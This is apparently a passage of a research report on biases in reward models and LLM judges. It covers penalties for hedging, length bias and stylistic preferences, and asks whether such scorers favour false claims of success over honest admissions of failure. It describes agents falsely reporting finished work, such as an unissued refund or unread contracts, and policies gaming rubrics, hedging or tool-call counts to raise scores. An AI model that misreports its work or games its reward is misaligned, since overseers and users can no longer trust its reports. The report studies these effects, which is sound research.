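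The OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used showed the smallest penalty, 9.4 points. But in a separate test on school mathematics, it picked the correct answer only about half the time, no better than guessing, so a hedge could not lower its accuracy much.

The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model always scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one, whether or not it had ranked the answers correctly. If the penalty reflected a judgment that the hedge was unnecessary, it should have been weaker on the questions the model got wrong.

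Fein and colleagues also repeated the confidence test with the words "low", "medium" and "high". They measured whether a reward model gave higher scores to higher stated confidence on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was positive but weak for the four recent models, at 0.35 for the best and between 0.07 and 0.27 for the others, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was practically zero for the OpenAssistant model.

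### Judges that grade one answer and judges that compare two

For LLM judges, the main test is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025). In one part, the judge sees a reference answer and marks each of 2,000 answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect. The other part has 823 pairs of responses to an instruction, with exactly one correct response in each pair. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt or confidence into the texts, and people checked that the results read naturally. In one pair, the correct response reads "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53", while the incorrect one gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty".

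The table shows how often each judge accepted correct answers by GPT-4, and how often it picked the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Correct answer, plain | With strengthener | With weakener | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
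| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Judges usually rank answers in the order Zhou and colleagues found, with plain statements first, strengtheners next and weakeners last. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers when judging them singly, but like the others it marked down weakeners when comparing pairs. Larger models were generally more consistent, though GPT-4o still rejected many correct hedged answers that it had accepted when stated plainly.

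A weakener also made GPT-4o better at rejecting wrong answers. It recognized 82.1% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were plain and 88.6% when they were hedged. The judge seems to treat a hedge as evidence against the answer, which makes it stricter with both correct and incorrect answers. It did this even though it had the reference answer, whereas a hedge is reasonable evidence when nothing else is known.

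Human judges in the same study graded answers by their correctness. Nine people in three groups graded 100 answers, with each group seeing one style. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. The sample is small, and the participants had a reference answer and a narrow question, whereas the raters behind the preference labels had neither and recorded what they liked. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

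Lee and colleagues then tested whether the bias could change a comparison between systems. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, won 58.6% of comparisons against a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5-turbo. When they added weakeners to only the stronger model's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8%. No real model hedges every response, so this is closer to a worst case than to what a developer would see. Still, training a model to express more doubt could by itself lower the model's ranking.

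Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, followed up on EMBER and at first also found a large penalty for hedging. In a pilot with 80 items in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), their judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded one answer at a time and accepted 95% of correct direct answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. After they rewrote the templates and enlarged the test to 5,120 items, the penalty disappeared, with the judge accepting 99.84% of correct direct answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

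The preference for direct wording remained when the judge compared answers in pairs. The judge was asked which answer was more correct and could declare a tie, so it had no need to choose by style. When both answers were correct and differed only in style, it still preferred the direct one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and declared a tie in the other four. When both answers were wrong, it declared a tie in 1,134 cases, preferred the direct answer in 116, and preferred the hedged one in 30.

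A direct wrong answer beat a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 comparisons. Every judge in EMBER did far worse, perhaps because Datta and Baitalik used easy questions and mild hedges, such as "I think" and "probably". Some of EMBER's weakeners are closer to a refusal, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". The two tests also used different judges, all from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how the judges of late 2026 respond to hedges.

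Even a tie-breaker can matter if developers use the verdicts as AI feedback. If a reward model were trained on those 1,280 pairs, its training data would show the direct answer winning almost every time but would not record that the judge had considered both answers correct.

### Changing what confidence earns

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. Both modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training a policy to earn higher rewards.

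PPO-M corrects the reward model before the policy trains on it. It takes the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, attaches a high confidence score $h$ and a low one $l$ to each, and continues training the reward model $R$ with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training pairs, and $x$ is the prompt, including the request for a confidence score. The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher when it states high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected response higher when it states low confidence. After this training, the reward model gave higher scores to rejected responses with low confidence, and its rankings of the original pairs hardly changed.

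PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what is left, and compares this with a running average $\Delta r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r-\Delta r)\,(s-0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ is set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A response worth 3 earns 4.6 if the policy states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 if it states 0.1. A response worth −1 earns −2.6 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.1. Confidence pays when the response is better than average, and doubt pays when it is worse.

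With $w=2$, the formula simplifies to $r=\Delta r+2s(\hat r-\Delta r)$, which is linear in $s$. A policy therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence when it expects to do slightly better than average, and no confidence when it expects to do slightly worse. Proper scoring rules avoid this weakness because they give the highest expected reward for reporting honest probabilities.

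Both remedies improved calibration, which is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the error was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. When the models answered without reasoning first, the error fell on all six test sets for both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

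Some calibration errors remained very large. On school mathematics, where Llama3-8B got only about 11% of its direct answers right, PPO-C reduced the error from 0.884 to 0.803. The models also did not clearly get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. When Llama3-8B was trained with PPO-M, the AUROC, which measures this ability, rose on three of the six test sets and fell on the other three. Much of the improvement seems to come from lower confidence in general.

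A version for DPO did better on this point. With Mistral-7B, it raised the AUROC on all six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62 and the calibration error fell from 0.177 to 0.051. Further DPO training on the same response pairs without the confidence terms also lowered the calibration error, to 0.116, so the extra data explains part of that drop.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C needs labels of right and wrong answers, which saves the cost of labeling but also limits both methods. PPO-M treats the chosen response as the one that deserves confidence. If raters had chosen the false message about the kettle, PPO-M would teach the reward model to prefer high confidence on that message and low confidence on the candid one.

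Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the response internally as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf h$. They average these lists over hedged answers and over the same answers in direct form. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf p$ that stands for hedging. They then remove that direction:

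$$\mathbf h_{\text{null}}=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the score no longer depends on how far the response lies along $\mathbf p$. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also favored direct wording more often when they had ranked the answer correctly. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the Skywork model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one in 65% of the cases it had ranked correctly and 34% of those it had ranked wrongly. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

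A developer can write the desired ranking of answers into an LLM judge's instructions. A prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" 3 points out of 5, a hesitant but entirely wrong answer 2, and a confident and entirely wrong answer 1. It counts an answer with no hedge as confident, which is how Marvin's readers took plain statements. The prompt works only if the judge knows the right answer, and the judge may not follow the scale.

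Some penalties on hedging are deliberate. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and rewards them for accurate claims. A model can game this reward by hedging everything, because vague claims are hard to mark wrong. The method therefore sets a limit on uncertain phrases, which is higher for longer descriptions, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each phrase over the limit. Five extra phrases cut the reward to about 60.7% of its original value. This is meant to discourage systematic hedging without punishing occasional doubt, but the penalty depends on the number of uncertain phrases, not on whether each doubt is justified.

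### How far a hedge resembles an admission

An agent that says "I couldn't issue your refund" is reporting an outcome it knows, whereas "I think your refund went through" expresses uncertainty. The admission contains no weakener, and the agent could even add a strengthener, such as "I'm certain that the refund failed." A scorer that reacts to words like "maybe" and "I think" might not react to either admission. Also, Lee and colleagues chose markers that don't change whether an answer is true, but replacing an admission of failure with a claim of success makes a true report false.

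The results carry over most easily to agents that are actually unsure. Suppose the refund tool returns "request accepted", and the agent writes "The shop's system accepted the refund, but I can't confirm that the bank has paid it." The caveat is a hedge like those in the experiments, and a scorer with the same bias would probably prefer the message without it. This is still a small inference, because the experiments used factual answers.

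These results are less direct evidence about admissions of failure, though two of the comparisons come fairly close. Leng and colleagues found that reward models preferred a bad response with high stated confidence to the same response with a confidence of 0 out of 10, which nearly disowns it. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, a hedged wrong answer usually lost to a direct answer that was equally wrong, even though only the hedged one warned the reader. An honest admission of failure differs from a false claim of success in a similar way, because only the admission warns the reader.

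Unlike an agent that gives a hedged answer, one that admits failure has nothing to deliver, so a scorer might mark down the admission whatever its tone. People, however, don't treat all refusals alike. Pasch (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' replies. Users chose refusals on ethical grounds significantly less often than refusals that cited technical limits, which are more like "I couldn't issue your refund".

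Assertive wording may also sway judges more in agent work than in these tests, though this too is an inference from factual questions. In EMBER and in the experiment by Datta and Baitalik, the judge could check a factual answer against a reference. A judge that sees only the two refund messages has no reference, so a preference for assertive wording could decide the verdict.

A better experiment would take one failed run and give it four closing messages: a plain claim of success, a hedged claim of success, a plain admission of failure and a hedged admission of failure. If plain admissions scored as well as plain claims and only the hedged messages lost points, the penalty would be for uncertain wording. If both admissions scored low, the penalty would be for admitting failure. Advani's rewriting test compared admissions only with confident claims, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

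## Does length help a claim and hurt an admission?

Many older reward models and LLM judges gave higher scores to longer answers, while several newer reward models penalize wordiness. Either tendency can help or hurt an honest report of failure, because the report can be shorter or longer than a false claim of success. The two messages about the kettle have 16 words each, so length could not cause a difference in their scores.

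### From a slight imbalance to a strong preference

A longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs, so raters can have good reasons for choosing it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's desirability, such as whether it is correct, from its information mass, the amount of information it contains. Part of the link between length and score reflects that information, and the rest is length bias, or credit for words that add nothing.

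In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the length bias through training on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels based on upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues for which a model wrote both a good response and a deliberately poor one. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD.

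Reward models trained on these data relied on length far more than such modest imbalances would suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The models learned little from most pairs and ranked them with almost no confidence. Their confident rankings, both right and wrong, mostly followed length. They seem to have learned to use length, which was easy to detect, in place of subtler features.

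Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train policies on these rewards. The average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Improvements at a given length accounted for only 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is rough because few answers were close enough in length to compare. It was 15.1% when training kept the policy closer to its starting point.

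They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In simulated comparisons with the starting model, LLM annotators preferred the resulting policies 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. Any preference the annotators had for length doesn't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers on both datasets, but these won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

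### Estimating a win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Asking a model for longer or shorter answers could easily change the benchmark's original win rate. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

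Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a formula to the judge's choices, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(q_x + \phi\,\tanh(d/s)\big)$$

Here $q_x$ combines the model's general strength with how it does on instruction $x$, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge's choices depend on length. $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

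Suppose that $q_x$ is −0.4 for one instruction, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term adds 0.61. The total is 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance drops to 40%, so according to the formula, the model was the favorite only because its answer was longer.

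With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the comparison used only 38 models and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The correction is incomplete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

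### Newer reward models and judges

Fein and colleagues tested length with school mathematics problems. Each problem had three answers: an incorrect one (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five they tested, picked the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several of the newer models picked it less often when it was wordy. Their developers had used training data curated to remove the preference for length, which may have overcorrected.

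Lamparth and colleagues measured how the same five reward models respond to ordinary variation in answer length. They generated 64 answers per prompt with a small Llama model and, for each prompt, calculated the correlation between the answers' lengths and their rewards.

| Reward model | General instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 | 0.030 |
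| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.024 |

The correlations for the four newer models are far below those Singhal and colleagues found, though the answers also came from different models. On mathematics, the correlations are close to zero, perhaps because ordinary answers differ less in length than the deliberately wordy ones.

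Reducing length bias doesn't stop a reward model from favoring detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the larger Llama-based Skywork model, which gave higher rewards to responses rewritten to include invented supporting details, even when their length stayed the same. A false report could therefore score higher by including invented details, without getting longer.

Rubrics can encourage long answers even when the judge applies them correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics went to criteria for whether a response contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria for whether claims are true or whether the response avoids something. A policy trained on medical questions with such rubrics wrote longer answers with more claims, including more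 incorrect ones.

Three strong judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%, and the trained policy lost most on conciseness. These judges don't always favor length, but they were instructed to rate conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with differently weighted rubrics, so they can't say how much of the growth in length came from the weights.

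Padding an answer with repetition is a cleaner test of length bias because the longer version is worse by design. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) ran this test on a small Qwen judge, which preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The test used only ten original answers per language, and repeated sentences are easier to spot than padding that sounds relevant.

### Longer trajectories

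There is less evidence that judges prefer longer agent trajectories. From a qualitative error analysis, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes an "effort bias", in which judges treat more tool use as more helpful. It also warns that agents could add irrelevant tool calls to raise their scores. KC defines a test for trajectory-length bias, which adds redundant steps to a good run, but reports no results from it. Advani conjectures that judges take long sequences of calls in AppWorld as a sign that the task is complete.

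Researchers have found conflicting results on how accuracy changes with trajectory length. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compare two runs, probably because they have to read twice as much. The lower accuracy on long trajectories could reflect difficulty following long records rather than a preference for them.

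*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that judges of web and computer agents did better on longer runs, largely because most of these were obvious failures. Only 17% of the longest runs succeeded in one test environment and 2% in another. *WorldBench* (2026) found that longer runs generally succeeded less often across nine models. A judge that preferred long runs would therefore tend to favor failures, whether or not the agents admitted them.

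### Short admissions and long ones

Suppose the agent handling the kettle refund gives up after the first error and writes only "I couldn't issue your refund." A false report might describe finding the order, confirming the return and sending $60 to the customer's card. A scorer that rewards length would favor the false report.

Suppose an agent has to check 40 contracts and reads only 25. The false report "I checked all 40 contracts and found no problems" is nine words long. An honest report would be longer, because it would name the 15 unread contracts and explain why the agent skipped them. A scorer would therefore favor the honest report if it rewards length and the false one if it penalizes length.

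| Reports compared | If the scorer rewards length | If the scorer penalizes length |
|---|---|---|
| Short admission, detailed false claim | Favors the false claim | Favors the admission |
| Detailed admission, short false claim | Favors the admission | Favors the false claim |

The table shows the effect of length alone. A reaction to the wording or to the failure itself could outweigh it. The trajectory of an honest failure can also be shorter or longer than that of a false success. An agent that stops early leaves a short trajectory, but on the easiest AppWorld tasks the honest failures involved more calls than the false successes.

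None of these studies tests either case directly. A direct test would give a scorer one failed run with short and long versions of both the admission and the false claim. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs a bare correct answer with long, persuasive but incorrect reasoning. This resembles a short admission next to a detailed false claim, except that the short answer solves the problem.

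Research on users suggests that a fuller admission can satisfy people more than a bare one. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised users' average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, though users were still more satisfied with made-up answers. An explanation adds both words and information, so the result doesn't show that length itself helped. LLM judges may also react differently from people.

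### What a length correction removes

A simple length penalty deducts the same amount for useful and useless words. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted eight points for every 100 tokens. Under this rule, a 50-token list of unread contracts lowers the reward by four points, and so does a 50-token paragraph thanking the customer. The list raises the total reward only if the reward model adds more than four points for it.

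The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the final figure runs from 29% to 52%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall. Training without the penalty left both trivia accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, but they did not measure hedging directly.

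Balancing the training data can also remove useful information. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won about equally often. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed, but accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. Lamparth and colleagues also cite experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. A request for a full account of unfinished work could well be such a prompt.

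The AlpacaEval formula has a similar limitation. If a model's longer answers win because they disclose what it could not do, the formula may attribute the gain to length and remove it. It can also overrate short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only strong answers of about the same length as the baseline's. The real win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the formula estimated 25.9% because it attributed the losses to brevity. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced the estimate to 12.2%. A model that answered every hard request with a one-line admission might benefit from the same error.

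More flexible corrections don't necessarily solve this. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line, but a curve based on length still can't distinguish padding from disclosure. Lamparth and colleagues tested another curve-based correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a system chooses between, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

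Fein and colleagues target padding more narrowly by applying their correction for hedging to concise and wordy versions of the same correct answer. Since the extra words in these pairs add little information, the correction may preserve more of the credit for disclosure. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Fein and colleagues did not test it on reports of unfinished work.

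## Do the models copy a human bias or exaggerate it?

Reward models and LLM judges copy some human biases and exaggerate others. The reward models in the main experiment favor lists about as much as people do, but choose long or jargon-heavy answers far more often. Even when a model copies a slight human preference exactly, developers who select or train on its scores can end up with the preferred feature in nearly every answer. A scorer that can't see what an agent did may also accept a false report without having learned a human bias.

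### Three routes to the same bias

A reward model can learn the bias from raters' choices, for example when people compare the two kettle messages without seeing the shop's database and mostly pick the one that promises the money.

The bias may also come from the judge's own training. An LLM judge starts out as a general-purpose model already trained on large amounts of text and usually on human or AI feedback, so it may favor assertive answers, or text that resembles its own, before anyone gives it a rubric.

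A scorer that sees only the final report can favor stated success without copying or exaggerating a human bias. It has to guess whether the work succeeded, and when most claims of success are true, believing them is the best guess.

These causes can combine, since raters who lacked access to the record pass their mistakes on through their labels, but each cause would produce different results. A scorer that only copies its raters should agree with people like those raters who see the same pair of responses. If the judge's own training is responsible, the judge should disagree with people who have the same information. If the cause is lack of access, the bias should shrink once the scorer has the record and can use it.

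### How a 55% preference grows

Suppose raters compare a confident and a candid version of the same report, and they pick the confident one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model fits these choices exactly when the sigmoid of the score gap $\Delta$ equals 0.55. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

The reward model correctly predicts the raters' choices. Its scores imply that 45 in 100 raters would pick the candid version, and 45 in 100 did.

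Selection discards that information. If the two versions are otherwise equal, a system that writes both and keeps the one with the higher score will keep the confident one every time, because any lead is enough to win. If the candid version scored an extra 0.3 for clarity, it would win every time instead.

Training a policy on the scores has a similar effect, though a less absolute one. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the starting model writes the confident version, and $p$ the probability after training. Only the gap in scores matters, so the candid version can have a score of zero. With just these two versions to choose from, training maximizes

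$$p\,\Delta-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward and the second is the penalty. At the maximum the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero, which gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of the confident version after training, and the fraction on the right is the odds before training. With $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is $0.20/0.05$, or about 4, so training multiplies the odds by about $e^4 \approx 55$.

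| Coefficient $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Confident share, starting from 50% | Confident share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If a policy starts out writing both versions equally often, it reproduces the raters' 55% only when $\beta$ is 1. With a smaller $\beta$, it favors the preferred version more strongly than the raters do. The table gives the optimum that training moves towards, but real training runs can stop well short of it.

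### People and models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared scorers directly with people, using their pairs of rewritten responses. They tested five features:

- length
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

None of the five is an admission of failure. Vagueness is perhaps the closest to this report's subject, because a vague report can leave out unfinished work.

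GPT-4o wrote the responses to 100 queries for each feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as LLM judges. Three people also judged each pair, and each chose the response they preferred or declared a tie. For vagueness, these were three of the researchers, because the queries were about language-technology research and required expertise.

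The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The published agreement rates imply that individual raters also disagreed with that majority in about 22% of votes, even though their own votes helped determine it. Raters were especially divided on length, agreeing unanimously on fewer than one in five pairs.

A reward model would sometimes disagree with human raters even if it had learned human preferences perfectly. In the 55% example, a majority of three independent raters would pick the confident version in about 57% of pairs. The reward model would pick it in every pair, so it would disagree with the majority about 43% of the time.

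That can't explain the results for length and jargon, where most people preferred the version without the feature. People chose the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60.1%. People chose the response with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the models chose it in 47.5%. A reward model that had learned these people's preferences would have picked the shorter or plainer version even more often than they did. On jargon, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on about 49%, so the models' choices had no visible connection with people's.

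The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of the pairs that tested structure, about as often as people did. They also preferred sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less. The LLM judges picked the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. That gap is consistent with a bias from the judges' own training, but the experiment does not identify its origin.

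Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated correlations between the five features and the choices, which averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, these people slightly disfavored the features that the model favored, so the model was not exaggerating a preference of theirs.

The training data may explain this. All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, almost the same as in the 55% example. But the reward models did not choose jargon in every rewritten pair, so other differences between the versions must often have outweighed the jargon.

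The labels favor jargon even though people in the experiment disliked it. In ordinary pairs, jargon comes with other things, such as expert knowledge, and raters may have chosen the responses for those. A reward model can then learn to reward the jargon itself. Another possible reason for the difference is that people notice jargon more easily when rewriting isolates it. A reward model could learn to reward confidence in the same way if raters choose confident answers because more of them are right. This explanation is an inference, because Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a reward model on data without the imbalance.

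The researchers tried to correct the reward models after they had been trained. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The chosen response remained the winner, so training on these pairs taught the reward model not to give a higher score for the feature. They used between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and added some ordinary pairs for two of the features. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench barely changed.

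| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain. The retraining pushed against every feature, including structure, where the models had already matched people. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the share of jargon choices to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%. The models still chose the longer response in 45.2% of pairs, well above the human 33.7%.

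These disagreements are compatible with LLM judges' good reputation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential test, found that strong judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Ordinary pairs often contain one plainly better answer, which both people and judges can recognize. Rewritten pairs lack most of the differences that make one answer plainly better, so a high overall agreement rate is weak evidence of how a judge would compare a candid and a false report of the same work.

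### Preferring an answer and checking it

Raters slightly disfavored hedged texts in their past choices, but the people in the EMBER study graded hedged and plain answers equally well. The EMBER graders judged correctness instead of preference, and they had a reference answer.

Raters with no dislike of doubt could still have made these choices if they didn't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 53% for answers with strengtheners and 32% for answers with weakeners. Suppose a rater compares one of each, and exactly one is right. If the errors are independent, the confident answer is the right one about 71% of the time, so a rater who can't check should pick it. Once the rater has the reference answer, the hedge adds no information about correctness.

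The question people are asked could also matter. Someone who knows that both answers are right may still prefer the direct one because it is easier to use. The two studies changed the question and the information together, so they can't show how much each contributes. An experiment could separate them by showing the same answers to four groups. Two groups would say which answer they prefer and two would say which is correct, and one group in each pair would also see the reference answer.

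The evidence on how the question affects ratings is better for LLM judges. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations that AI systems give when they deny a request. The researchers could check exactly whether changing the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed. They asked three judges to rate each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing those facts would work, and how good it was overall.

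When asked whether the explanations were true, the judges rated 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5. These ratings barely distinguished explanations whose advice worked from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). That alone is not a mistake, because a true reason can still be incomplete advice. But the ratings also barely tracked the explanations' fidelity (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). Asking whether the advice would work produced more accurate ratings, though the improvement varied by judge. The AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B and only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B.

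Style can still affect an LLM judge's verdict when the judge knows the correct answer. In EMBER, GPT-4o marked down hedged answers even with a reference answer, so in that case the model added a bias that people with the same information did not show. Comparing answers in pairs may also let style affect the verdict, since the judge that Datta and Baitalik tested ignored mild hedges only when it graded answers one at a time.

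Raters who compare two final reports without the agent's record are much like the raters behind ordinary preference data. They say which report they prefer but can't check whether either is true. Graders who look up the refund in the database and say whether it went through are closer to the people in EMBER. The two groups' labels could differ sharply even if the same people did both jobs.

### Refusals

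Like an honest failure, a refusal leaves the user without what they asked for, and people often react badly to refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's finding that refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's win rate in Chatbot Arena from 36% to 8%.

Kireyev measured what users do after a refusal instead of how they vote. The same model sometimes answers a prompt and sometimes refuses a nearly identical one, which creates a natural experiment in existing chat logs. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. There was no clear effect in the other six.

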